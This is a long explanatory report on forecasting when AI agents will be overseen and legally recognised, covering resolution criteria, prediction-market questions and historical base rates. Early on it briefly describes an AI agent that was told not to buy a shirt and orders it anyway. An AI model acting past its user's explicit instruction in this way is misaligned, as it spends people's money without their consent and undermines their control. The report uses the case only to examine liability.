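# Forecasting when AI agents will be overseen and legally recognised

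## What is being forecast, and the ideas a reader needs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools or accounts with little human direction. Companies now sell agents that write code, order goods and deal with customers, and institutions have begun to respond. Lawyers, policy researchers and forecasters try to predict when three kinds of response will occur: industry's own rules, government oversight, and formal legal standing for agents. A timeline for AI agents is a set of these predicted dates, ideally with a probability for each.

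### AI agents

No definition of "AI agent" is generally accepted. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that even the leading developers stress different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and use of tools. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives a definition closer to ordinary usage, in which an agent takes fairly general instructions, makes a plan, and carries it out with tools, for instance by sending an email or executing a contract. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, treats being agentic as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more independently it plans and adapts, and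 the more directly it acts. On that view, a program that breaks into a computer network is more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes an agent that is told to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and orders one anyway. The retailer has an order from the customer's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. These records can all be accurate without settling the dispute, because none of them links the charge to the task. The order can go through simply because the customer gave the application standing permission to use the shop account weeks earlier. The retailer's system checks only that permission, and the instruction not to buy never leaves the provider's system.

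Who pays for the shirt depends on the country and the payment method. An American cardholder who dislikes what an agent chose has an incentive to present the complaint as a failure of delivery or acceptance, and according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the merchant bears the resulting loss in practice. In Britain, a consumer who authenticates a payment with a PIN or a fingerprint is ordinarily bound by it, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

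Agents could handle much larger transactions than buying a shirt. Hadfield cites a test for advanced agents proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI. The agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. To pass, it would probably have to sign supply contracts, set prices and perhaps hire people, and a supplier with a grievance would need to know whom to sue.

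### Three institutional responses

Industry self-governance consists of the standards, commitments and checks that companies adopt without being legally required to. One example is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) describes how it creates cryptographically signed records called mandates. An "Intent Mandate" holds the user's instructions to the agent, such as a price limit, and a "Cart Mandate" confirms the particular purchase. A retailer and a bank could use these records to establish what the owner of the shirt had authorised, but Luitel points out that AP2 has no rule for who must bear the loss.

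State oversight consists of rules, reviews, registration or enforcement by a public authority, and it can be binding or advisory. On 22 January 2026, Singapore's government published advisory guidance for organisations that deploy agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, calls it the first of its kind. The guidance advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data, and to set checkpoints at which a human must approve the next step. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

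Formal legal recognition is a law or court ruling that gives an AI agent, or an entity that an agent runs, a defined standing in law. The most limited form appears in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws offered to American states. Under it, the actions of "electronic agents" bind the people who use them, whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction. *Automated transaction*, the Maine Legislature's enactment, allows two such agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The model statute's drafters regarded the electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, and their definition of a "person" covers individuals, companies and public bodies but not software.

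The fullest form of legal recognition would make the agent a legal person, which is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Hadfield reduces this to being able to sue and be sued, which companies can do but AI agents cannot.

So far, law has sometimes come before company practice, so the three responses need not run in order from company action to regulation to full legal standing. The 1999 act gave software agents a place in contract law about a quarter of a century before Google wrote a payment protocol for them. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that 49 of the 50 states have adopted the act, and that under it a consumer may be able to get out of a purchase if the agent's provider gave no chance to prevent or correct an error. Providers cannot contract out of this rule, so many of them ask the user to confirm an order before they complete it.

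Governments can also influence industry standards. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would direct NIST, the federal standards institute, to identify or develop technical standards for proving that a user had delegated authority to an agent. If the bill passed, government action would produce the sort of protocol that Google developed without government prompting.

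Full legal personhood does seem unlikely to arrive before some binding state oversight, although the same statute could introduce both. This rests on Hadfield's argument that agents could not sue and be sued without a public register to identify them, and that they would need assets or insurance to meet claims. Private registers would not be enough, because they can manage only the relations between their own members and the parties to a transaction. Thin recognition does not require state oversight first. Forecasters do better to estimate a date for each response separately and then ask whether one makes another more likely.

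### Forecast, scenario and roadmap

A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date. A scenario is a story about one possible course of events. A roadmap sets out the steps towards a goal its author wants to reach. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the British government's science office (GO-Science), defines roadmaps similarly, as representations of the stages leading to a "strategic goal or preferred future", and describes scenarios as compelling stories about a range of possible futures.

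The sentence "AI agents will be legally recognised by 2035" could appear in a forecast, a scenario or a roadmap. As a forecast, it lacks a probability and a clearly defined event. A generous reader could say that Maine settled the matter long ago, while a strict one could wait for a court to let an agent sue in its own name. In a scenario, the sentence might end a story in which an agent-run business fails in 2029 and leaves its creditors with nobody to sue, a state opens a register of agents in 2031, and a court allows a registered agent to defend a claim in 2034. The story's author has to think it coherent, but not necessarily likely. In a roadmap, the sentence is a target, and a campaigner or a company that wants to sell agent-run businesses would list the steps towards it, such as a draft statute, a sponsor and a pilot scheme. If 2035 ended without the law, the campaigner would call the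 project late and set a new date, but a forecaster would have to score the original prediction.

The confusion has already arisen over *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in April 2025 in which AI rapidly overtakes human ability. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working a future out in detail yields specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even when any particular one is improbable. The probability of a whole story falls quickly as steps are added. If each of the three steps in the story about the failed business has a 70% chance, given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. With six such steps, the chance is about 12%.

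Several newspapers nevertheless reported *AI 2027* as a confident prediction for 2027 and later reported that its authors had postponed it. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, corrected these reports in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, writing that the press had compared its old modal year (the single most likely year) with new medians. The two can differ by years. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The modal year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, did move his median for human-level general AI, from 2028 at publication to December 2030 by January 2026. That is a real change of two to three years, but measuring it from 2027 makes it look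 about a year larger.

GO-Science objects more basically that most forecasting models project past trends on the assumption that the system will keep working the same way, so they become unreliable over longer periods. This is a fair warning about any date in the 2040s. The objection is weaker against a forecaster who is free to doubt the model and spread the probability widely, and a scenario can't replace a forecast when somebody has to decide how much to spend on a precaution.

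### Four terms

A probability by a date is the chance that the event happens at any time up to that date. The Metaculus question *Will AI be given legal rights or be protected from abuse* asked whether this would happen anywhere in the United States before 2035. Metaculus pools its users' forecasts, and at the end of 2024 the pooled answer from 213 forecasters was 22%. That number is now old, but forecasts are usually stated in this form. It implies a 78% chance that the event doesn't happen before 2035, and the same forecaster must give at least 22% for any later date.

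The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. In Metaculus' *When will U.S. law recognize an artificial entity as a natural person?* (2023), the median of an early, small group of 26 forecasters was October 2050. The median alone does not show how widely the forecast was spread. The group put a quarter of its probability before late November 2041 and more than a fifth after the start of 2070. The event is also peculiar, because a natural person is a human being, and a legislature could give agents the full legal status of a company without recognising them as natural persons.

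A base rate is how often, or how fast, an event happened in a set of comparable past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. If 4 of 100 comparable bills became law (an invented figure), the base rate is 4%, and a forecaster would start near 4% for the AI AGENT Act before considering anything special about it. The choice of cases matters more than the arithmetic. Someone who took the 1999 act as the only precedent would start at 98%, because 49 of 50 states adopted it.

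A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event assuming that something else happens first. Hadfield, for example, sees a "reasonable chance", with no number attached, that agents will need the capacity to sue and be sued if the developers' vision of them comes to pass. Without that condition, the claim would be much bolder. To get an overall probability, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each condition by the probability of the event under that condition, then adds the results. Suppose legal personhood by 2035 has a 20% chance if a state first creates a register of agents and a 1% chance if none does. If the register itself has a 30% chance, the overall probability is 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 1%, or 6.7%.

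### Who uses the dates

Legislators need to know whether a law will fit the technology that exists while it is in force. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, modelled on product safety law, with rules for particular uses. Hadfield recounts that lawmakers had to make major last-minute revisions after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They had in effect expected general-purpose AI to arrive later than it did. If a legislature instead expects a technology too early, it uses scarce time on systems that do not exist and fixes definitions that the real ones may not fit. The drafters of the 1999 act needed only a note in their commentary to hedge. They thought it conceivable that software would come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" within the act's useful life, and they wrote that courts could then read the definition accordingly.

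For companies, the consequences of a wrong forecast can come quickly. Perplexity, an AI search company, offered a shopping agent that logged into users' Amazon accounts with their permission. In March 2026 a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, the trade publication PYMNTS reported, on the ground that the agent also needed Amazon's permission. A company that expects permissive rules too soon risks building a product that a court can stop, while one that expects them too late keeps asking customers to confirm every purchase when its rivals no longer do. Since 1 January 2026, PYMNTS also reported, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, altered or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system was to blame, as some firms may have hoped to do.

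An insurer that predicts too early a date for agents' liability ties up capital and staff in a product with few buyers. Predicting too late a date is probably worse, because ordinary business policies may already cover losses that agents cause, at premiums that didn't account for them. Insurers also have a direct interest in when agents become legal persons, because on Hadfield's account an agent that people can sue might need its own policy.

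Researchers use the forecast dates to decide what to study first. If a law passes sooner than they expected, their evidence reaches the legislature after the vote. Researchers who expect a law too early may spend years on the rights of artificial persons and give too little attention to more immediate problems, such as the missing record behind a $30 shirt.

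## Defining the event to be dated

The claim that AI agents will be legally recognised by 2035 fails the clairvoyance test, which forecasters associate with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* define the test as whether somebody who really saw the future could say definitively that the event had or had not happened. A clairvoyant who looked at the end of 2035 might see a company with an AI manager, a judge who enforced an order that no human had reviewed, and twenty states with laws against AI personhood, and still not know whether to answer yes. Metaculus advises authors to replace such a claim with several narrower ones. For instance, it splits the decline of the United States as a world power into questions about GDP rankings, the dollar's role as a reserve currency and the national debt.

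FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a company that sells AI forecasting tools, gives a more everyday example. "Will Waymo expand to London?" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger in a driverless car, and these would come months apart. Resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine which event counts.

### A ladder of thresholds

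Institutional responses to AI agents also come in stages, and the gaps between them can be far longer than months. The stages below run from easiest to hardest. A forecaster should choose one before estimating a date.

| Rung | Industry self-governance | State oversight | Formal legal recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Published: a company or industry body releases a rule | Guidance: a public authority issues advice | An agent's acts bind its user |
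| 2 | Adopted: named companies apply the rule in products on sale | Registration duty: operators must register their agents | An AI may manage an entity |
| 3 | Audited: an outside body checks compliance | Power to block: an authority may stop an agent's sale or use | An AI-run entity may sue and own property |
| 4 | Enforced: a company that breaks the rule pays a price | Power used: an authority has stopped an agent | An AI itself is a legal person |

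Google's payment protocol reached the first stage of self-governance when Google published it. To define "adopted", a forecaster needs to specify which companies count and how many must reject orders that don't comply, because many companies will say they support a protocol long before they do this. A workable threshold would be three of the five largest American online retailers accepting agents' orders only with a signed mandate. The rule would count as "enforced" only if a payment network fined or cut off a retailer that ignored it.

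An audit belongs on this ladder only if the company was free to refuse it. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026, Associated Press) reports that California's governor signed a law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. Audits under that law count as state oversight because developers must undergo them.

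Singapore's advisory framework is on the first rung of oversight. New York's law on companion chatbots, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, is an example of a power to block. If a chatbot uses banned features with a child, the state attorney general can sue the developer, and the penalties include shutting the chatbot down. This law would not settle a question about agents, because a chatbot that only talks is hardly an agent. But it shows that a legislature can skip a rung, since the shutdown penalty applies whether or not anybody registered the product. "Power used" requires an order that stops something. Levy also reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, but a lawsuit alone does not meet that requirement.

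The 1999 act on electronic transactions puts almost every American state on the first rung of legal recognition. The second rung is harder to judge. Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Decentralized autonomous organizations* (2021) summarises a law, in effect since 1 July 2021, that lets smart contracts (programs that carry out agreed terms automatically) run a limited liability company. Founders could declare such a company "algorithmically managed", although under Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 73, Senate* (2021) it still needed at least one member. Legislators narrowed the law a year later. According to Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*, management now belongs to the members, or to the members together with any smart contracts. A contract that pays out when a vote passes does not pursue a goal over many steps, so Wyoming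 probably hasn't reached the second rung, but whoever writes a forecasting question should decide in advance whether such a law counts.

A clearer case is Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft of 2 June that would create an "artificial intelligence company" with a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. These companies would operate in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which selected firms work under relaxed or special rules. The company could sue and be sued in its own name, so a single statute would reach both the second and third rungs. The agent would stay below the fourth, because only the owner could start a lawsuit in the company's name and a state official could order the company dissolved. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the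 draft in the legislature.

Companies can treat AI systems as managers or directors before the law does. Quinn describes a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the staff, though no statute makes it the legal manager. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that a program called Vital had joined its board. This was not an appointment under Hong Kong law, and a managing partner later conceded that the firm treated Vital as a member with observer status.

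### Four questions from one claim

"AI agents gain legal recognition" can now become four questions. Each covers whether the event happens under federal law or the law of any US state before January 1, 2036. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires absolute dates because readers may see a phrase like "in the next ten years" many years after it was written. The questions use the Delaware draft's definition of an AI agent, which is software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts towards set goals without routine human supervision. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

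| Question | What must happen | Source of truth | Edge cases | Illustrative probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding purchase | A state's highest court or a federal appeals court holds a user to a contract that an AI agent made and no human reviewed | The published opinion | Fixed programs, such as automatic reordering, do not count; nor do settlements | 75% |
| AI manager | A state starts accepting companies under a statute that expressly lets an AI agent manage them | The statute and the official notice that opens the scheme | Temporary trials count; Wyoming's law does not; later repeal changes nothing | 50% |
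| AI-run company in court | A court enters judgment in a case to which such a company is a party in its own name | The court's docket | A suit that the human owner starts for the company counts; arbitration does not | 25% |
| AI as legal person | A statute in operation, or a ruling no longer open to appeal, lets an AI system itself own property, sue and be sued | The statute or opinion | A company that an AI runs does not count | 2% |

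A forecaster who held these views could honestly call legal recognition likely or very unlikely, depending on how the event is defined. Anyone who counts the 1999 act as recognition would have to put the probability at 100%.

The question about an AI-run company in court requires a judgment, which the third rung does not. Delaware's draft would give the company capacity to sue on the same day it allowed the agent to manage, so a question about capacity alone would nearly duplicate the one about AI managers. No AI-run company can be in court under such a statute until a state accepts one, so the 25% for a judgment can't exceed the 50% for AI managers. Together they imply a 50% chance of a judgment if a scheme opens in time.

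The Delaware draft also shows why the question about legal persons needs its edge cases. It defines "person" to include an AI agent "when used with respect to the manager". This is a drafting convenience that lets the ordinary language of company law apply to software, but someone who searched the statute book for the word could claim that Delaware had made AI a person. Press coverage can mislead in the same way. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, used a headline about giving AI agents their own legal identity and described an entity that could sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits, but in the draft that entity is the company.

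The criteria should also explicitly exclude laws that deny AI personhood, because on a very literal reading they give AI "a defined standing in law". Idaho passed such a law in 2022 and Utah did in 2024, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review. An Ohio bill that the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* discusses would do the same, and James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported a similar plan in Kentucky. These laws bear much less on the question about AI managers because, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* points out, they do not address whether non-persons may run a corporation.

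### Two real questions about personhood

Metaculus asks when US law will recognise an artificial entity as a "natural person", and the median answer was October 2050. Companies such as Apple and Toyota own property, sign contracts and go to court as juristic persons, so the question, read literally, requires a legal status for AI that even they lack. It would not count Delaware's companies, however common they became, or any law against cruelty to AI systems. The literal reading is also imprecise. Forrest, a former federal judge, notes in the Yale Law Journal Forum that US law has never had a single definition of who counts as a person, and a legislature might someday extend "natural person" for one narrow purpose.

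Manifold's *When will a US court first rule that an AI is legally a person?* sets a much lower bar. Manifold is a site where users trade on future events, mostly with play money. The question covers both natural and juristic persons, accepts a ruling from any US court, and counts the ruling immediately, even if a higher court later overturns it. If the law creates a new category of "AI person", the question's managers must judge whether it carries most of the rights of other legal persons, such as making contracts, suing, being sued and owning property. That would be hard to decide for an AI with two of those four rights.

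This question would miss anything a legislature did on its own. If a state made agents legal persons by statute in 2031 and no court ruled on the point until 2038, the answer would be 2038. A single trial judge's ruling could also resolve the question, even if it was reversed a month later. Manifold's *Will an animal in the US be recognized as a person* handles reversals better, because a district court's recognition does not count if the appeals court reverses it and the Supreme Court lets the reversal stand. It also excludes the Colombian hippos that a US court recognised as "interested persons" in 2021, because they lived abroad.

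In April 2025, Manifold's 15 traders had an expected date of 2053, and by May 2026 it was 2050. Metaculus' median is also 2050, although its event is far harder to bring about. Any court that declared an AI to be a natural person would settle Manifold's question too, so Manifold's date should be much earlier. Some of the closeness may arise because an expected date is an average, which a small chance of a very late date pulls later than the median. But both small crowds were probably answering a general question about AI personhood and paying little attention to the criteria.

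Forecasts on related Manifold questions support this suspicion. In May 2026, traders gave a 22% chance that any country would grant an AI legal personhood by the end of 2030, and a 35% chance that a government would recognise an AI as a "person" deserving some rights before 2029. The second question presumably has the higher probability, despite its earlier deadline, because its wording is less demanding. Manifold's *Will the US recognize AI property rights under federal law before 2040?* stood at 38% in May 2026. Manifold's *Will some AIs have a right to own property* also counts state laws and court rulings and runs until 2050, yet it stood at 30% in September 2025. Almost anything that satisfied the federal question would satisfy the broader one, so the broader one should be at least as likely. Opinion may have shifted in the eight months between the readings, but anyone who gave both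 numbers on the same day would be contradicting themselves. Comparing overlapping questions is a quick way to check any set of forecasts for consistency.

Manifold's *When will US Supreme Court hear a case on AI legal personhood?* resolves when the Court agrees to hear a case, even if the justices take it in order to reject the AI's claim. Its six traders gave the 2030s a 45% chance, which is weak evidence about when an AI might win.

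### Common faults and how to repair them

If a question asks about a "major" law without defining "major", the answer depends on how journalists describe the law. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, covered an Illinois law of July 2026 that sets transparency and reporting duties for the largest AI models, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The title uses the word "landmark", although the law mirrors earlier ones in California and New York. A better question replaces "major" with features that a reader can find in the statute, such as a binding duty on companies that deploy agents and a maximum fine of at least $1 million. FutureSearch does this in a model question on driverless cars, which requires the President to sign a bill that gives a named agency explicit authority over automated driving. Executive orders,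 agency rules and state laws don't count.

Announcements often make proposals sound like enacted laws. A Delaware resolution on the subject only sent the matter to the state's AI commission, which was to draft legislation by January 2026, CoastTV reported. But when the governor signed it, a sponsor spoke in an official Delaware News release of "this new sandbox program".

Even after a law passes, several dates could count as the event. Suppose Delaware enacted its current draft on 30 June 2027. The main sections would be "effective immediately", but the state could take until 30 December to implement them. The committee in charge would then normally have 30 days to decide on each application, with extensions available, so the first company might appear in early 2028. The act would expire on 30 June 2030 unless the legislature extended it. Without an extension, a question about whether such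 a law was in force on 1 January 2031 would resolve no, while a question about whether one had ever been in force would resolve yes. A forecasting question should therefore specify which date counts and how a later lapse affects the answer.

Voluntary requests can look like orders when companies comply with them. If a government asks a developer to hold back a model and the developer agrees, the government has affected the release without using any legal power. The answer to a question about restricted model releases can depend on that difference. The criteria should count a request as an order only if it is made in a written instrument that cites a legal authority and carries a penalty for refusal. Requests that companies obey voluntarily may still matter a great deal, and a separate question should cover them.

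The best-known symbolic gesture is Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of "citizenship" to Sophia, a humanoid robot that is essentially a chatbot. That year Tokyo also gave "residency" to an online system with the persona of a seven-year-old boy. Both were gimmicks, but a question about whether any country would treat an AI as a citizen could have resolved yes because of Sophia. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists such "spurious resolutions" among the common failures of forecasting questions. A question can avoid this by requiring a statute, regulation or judgment that lets the AI do something with legal effect, such as bring a claim or hold title to property. That test would also exclude the European Parliament's 2017 resolution, which only asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots.

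Criteria can also be too strict. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a Rethink Priorities study, describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the question resolved no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never gave it. A question writer who cares about the event itself should name a fallback source. For the AI manager question in the table, that could be the state's public company register, in case no official notice appears.

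Some ambiguities will still remain. FutureSearch suggests reading the reasons given with the first forecasts and redrafting the criteria if the disagreement is over what the question means instead of what will happen.

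## Getting a starting estimate from past cases

Once a forecaster has fixed the criteria for an event, similar past events can supply a first estimate of its date, before the forecaster considers anything specific to AI. In *When Will AI Agents Get Their Wagner Act?*, Ric Shreves (2026) looks for such events in American economic history. Congress passed the Wagner Act in July 1935, almost 49 years after the American Federation of Labor formed in December 1886. The act gave workers a legal framework for union elections and collective bargaining. Shreves thinks delays like this are typical. In his account, a new kind of economic actor gains power, existing institutions can't govern it, something goes badly wrong, and a legal framework follows a generation or more after the actor first appeared.

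The essay gives two other cases. Shreves estimates that the industrial corporation had existed for roughly half a century when the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 completed its "basic regulatory infrastructure". Congress created the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in 1913, but it gained operational independence from the Treasury only through an accord in March 1951. Shreves adds that the principle of central bank independence did not fully take hold until the early 1980s, which would make the gap almost seventy years.

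Shreves gives no date for AI agents and concludes only that the wait is "likely to be long". If the wait were again half a century, counting from 2025, a framework would arrive in 2075.

Shreves has three reservations about the analogy. Agents went from a research curiosity to working economic actors in about five years, far faster than unions or corporations did, which could shorten the wait or bring on the crisis sooner. Agents are also opaque: even an AI system's developers can't fully interpret how it reached a decision, whereas regulators can trace a failed bank's balance sheet. And labour law and central banking worked within national borders, but developers may train a model in one country and host it in a second for users in a third. Speed probably moves the date earlier, while opacity and the lack of borders probably move it later, so a forecaster can't tell from these reservations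 whether to lengthen or shorten the fifty years.

### How firm the half-century is

Three cases from one country are a very small reference class. Shreves also picked cases in which a framework eventually arrived. Suppose ten new kinds of actor appeared, three got a framework after fifty years, and the other seven still had none after sixty. Someone who looked only at those three would call fifty years typical, although the median wait for all ten would be more than sixty.

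The selection could also err in the other direction, because an essay about long vacuums might leave out an actor that legislators dealt with in three years. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, describes almost the opposite pattern from Shreves's, in which early enthusiasm for a technology often gives way to social panic and legal suppression. If that pattern is common, the essay omits many quick cases.

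The dates are also a matter of choice. Shreves gives no starting year for the industrial corporation, but half a century before 1934 is about 1884. Legal scholar Susan Pace Hamill's *The Origins Behind the Limited Liability Company* (1998) dates general incorporation statutes, which let founders form a corporation without a special charter, to the late 1830s and 1840s. Starting in 1840 is at least as defensible as starting in 1884, and it lengthens the lag from 50 years to 94.

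Shreves mentions two earlier laws, the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914, but does not end the lag at either. He calls the Sherman Act the first major federal attempt to constrain corporate power. A forecasting question about the first binding federal law of that kind would have resolved in 1890, 6 years after the later starting date and 50 years after the earlier one. The same history therefore supports a lag of 6, 50 or 94 years, depending on the start and end dates chosen.

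The central bank is a poor match for a different reason. Congress created the Federal Reserve by statute, so it had legal standing from its first day. The change that took until 1951 reduced the government's control over the bank, whereas state oversight would increase the government's control over AI agents.

### New technologies

Powered flight is a natural alternative, because lawmakers had to deal with a new machine. The Wright brothers first flew on 17 December 1903, and President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, a lag of a little over 22 years. The act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. According to the FAA (2012), today's federal aviation regulator, it created the first organisation responsible for regulating civil aviation.

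The gap shrinks quickly if the clock starts later. Schamel writes in *FAA History* that most flying between 1903 and 1914 was a sport for the wealthy, so a forecaster might start in 1914 and get 12 years. Another might start with regular passenger service. Western Air Express, one of the first American airlines to offer it, began on 23 May 1926, according to RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020). The law had come three days earlier.

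AI agents are already on sale, so a forecaster who counts from their first sale should also count from the start of commercial aviation. Counting from the Wrights' first flight instead would add a decade or two of delay unrelated to legislatures.

The end date also depends on which law or agreement is counted. The FAA notes that Congress passed a narrower law in 1925 that let airlines carry mail under contract, while *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) points to the Chicago Convention of 1944, which set common rules for international air travel 41 years after the first flight. Aviation also doesn't fit Shreves's account of why laws arrive. Industry leaders pressed for the 1926 act because they believed the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action.

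One technology is too few for a reference class. A serious estimate would need perhaps ten, with the start and end of the lag defined the same way for each. There is some evidence that lags have shortened since the 1920s. *Accountability in AI* (2021) compared AI with data protection and found that the step from widespread discussion of principles to proposals for EU regulation took about half as long for AI. But this is a single comparison, and it covers the time to a proposal rather than to a law.

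### New kinds of company

For questions about an AI agent that manages a company, the closest precedents are new legal forms of business. The limited liability company, or LLC, protects its owners from the company's debts while letting them pay tax as partners, so the profits are taxable only once. According to Hamill, lawyers and accountants for an oil explorer, Hamilton Brothers, took an LLC bill to Alaska's legislature in April 1975, where it failed twice. They took an identical bill to Wyoming, which enacted it, apparently without a struggle. It became the first LLC statute on 4 March 1977, less than two years after the first bill.

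The spread to other states was much less even. Florida followed in 1982, and then no state acted for eight years. The running total, including the District of Columbia, was as follows.

| End of year | 1977 | 1982 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1996 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jurisdictions with an LLC statute | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 18 | 36 | 48 | 51 |

Hamill attributes the pause to the federal tax authority, the IRS. Few businesses wanted the new form until they knew that the IRS would tax it as a partnership, and the agency did not rule on this publicly until September 1988. Fewer than a hundred businesses had become LLCs by then, but more than 210,000 had done so by the end of 1995.

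More than half of the jurisdictions had a statute about five years after the ruling, although a forecaster in 1987, having seen two statutes in ten years, could reasonably have expected the rest to take generations. Alaska, where the idea started, passed its law in June 1994, nineteen years after the first bill. The date when any state first passes a law can be very different from the date when a particular state does.

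The LLC's starting date is as uncertain as aviation's. The law professor Charles Murdock traces its statutes to partnership association laws of the 1800s, which never became popular. Hamill's account suggests either 1960, when federal tax rules first left a safe path for such an entity, or the late 1960s, when Hamilton Brothers began to use foreign equivalents. Wyoming passed its statute 17 years after the first of these dates and about a decade after the second.

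States have also passed laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are companies that blockchain software helps to govern. Members make decisions through smart contracts, and the first modern DAO appeared in 2016. Vermont's governor signed a law on blockchain business in May 2018 (Vermont Legislature, *S.269 (Act 205)*, 2018). Wyoming followed in 2021, Tennessee in April 2022 and Utah in March 2023 (Nord, *Comparison of Utah, New Hampshire, and Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organizations Legislation*, 2023). New Hampshire's governor signed a bill in July 2024 (LegiScan, *NH HB645*, 2024), and Alabama's governor signed one in April 2026. West Virginia's code now contains a similar act (West Virginia Legislature, *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act*, 2026).

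That makes at least seven states within eight years of Vermont's law, compared with only two in the LLC's first eight years. But some attempts failed. Virginia's legislative brief *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2025) reports that one bill there failed in committee in 2023 and the governor vetoed another in 2025.

The count of seven depends on a broad definition. Vermont's law does not mention DAOs by name, and Nord calls Wyoming the first state to recognise them explicitly. Counting from Wyoming's law would make the lag from the first DAO five years instead of two. The Block's *Alabama governor signs bill creating legal framework for DAO-like nonprofit entities* (2026) calls Alabama only the second state, apparently because it counts only laws for nonprofit associations, the first of which Wyoming passed in 2024.

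A statute can also pass and then be little used. HSF Kramer's *The Rise and Recognition of the DAO* (2022) found about 466 registrations in Wyoming by July 2022, 49 in Vermont and fewer than five in Tennessee.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organised labour | American Federation of Labor, 1886 | Wagner Act, 1935 | 49 years |
| Industrial corporation | About 1884 (implied by Shreves) | Securities Exchange Act, 1934 | 50 years |
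| Industrial corporation | About 1884 | Sherman Act, 1890 | 6 years |
| Central bank | Federal Reserve, 1913 | Accord with the Treasury, 1951 | 38 years |
| Powered flight | First flight, 1903 | Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 22 years |
| Powered flight | End of the sporting era, 1914 | Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 12 years |
| LLC, first statute | First bill, 1975 | Wyoming, 1977 | 2 years |
| LLC, half of jurisdictions | Wyoming, 1977 | 26th of 51, 1993 | 16 years |
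| LLC, all jurisdictions | Wyoming, 1977 | 51st of 51, 1996 | 19 years |
| DAO, first statute | First modern DAO, 2016 | Vermont, 2018 | 2 years |
| DAO, half of states | Vermont, 2018 | Not yet (at least 7 of 50) | More than 8 years |

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from which event is counted, not from how fast lawmakers act. The first statute in any of the fifty states can come within two years because its sponsors need to persuade only the most receptive legislature, while a national framework has to pass Congress. Forecasters can convert these lags into yearly rates to estimate the chance for each year, but the rates will be only as good as the dates chosen to measure the lags.

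### The share of bills that pass

Another base rate is the share of AI bills that become law. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,208 state AI bills in 2025, of which 144 (11.9%) became law. In 2024, 99 of 634 (15.6%) did, so the number of laws rose while the success rate fell. The Institute for Law & AI gives the 2025 totals as over 1,200 bills and almost 150 laws.

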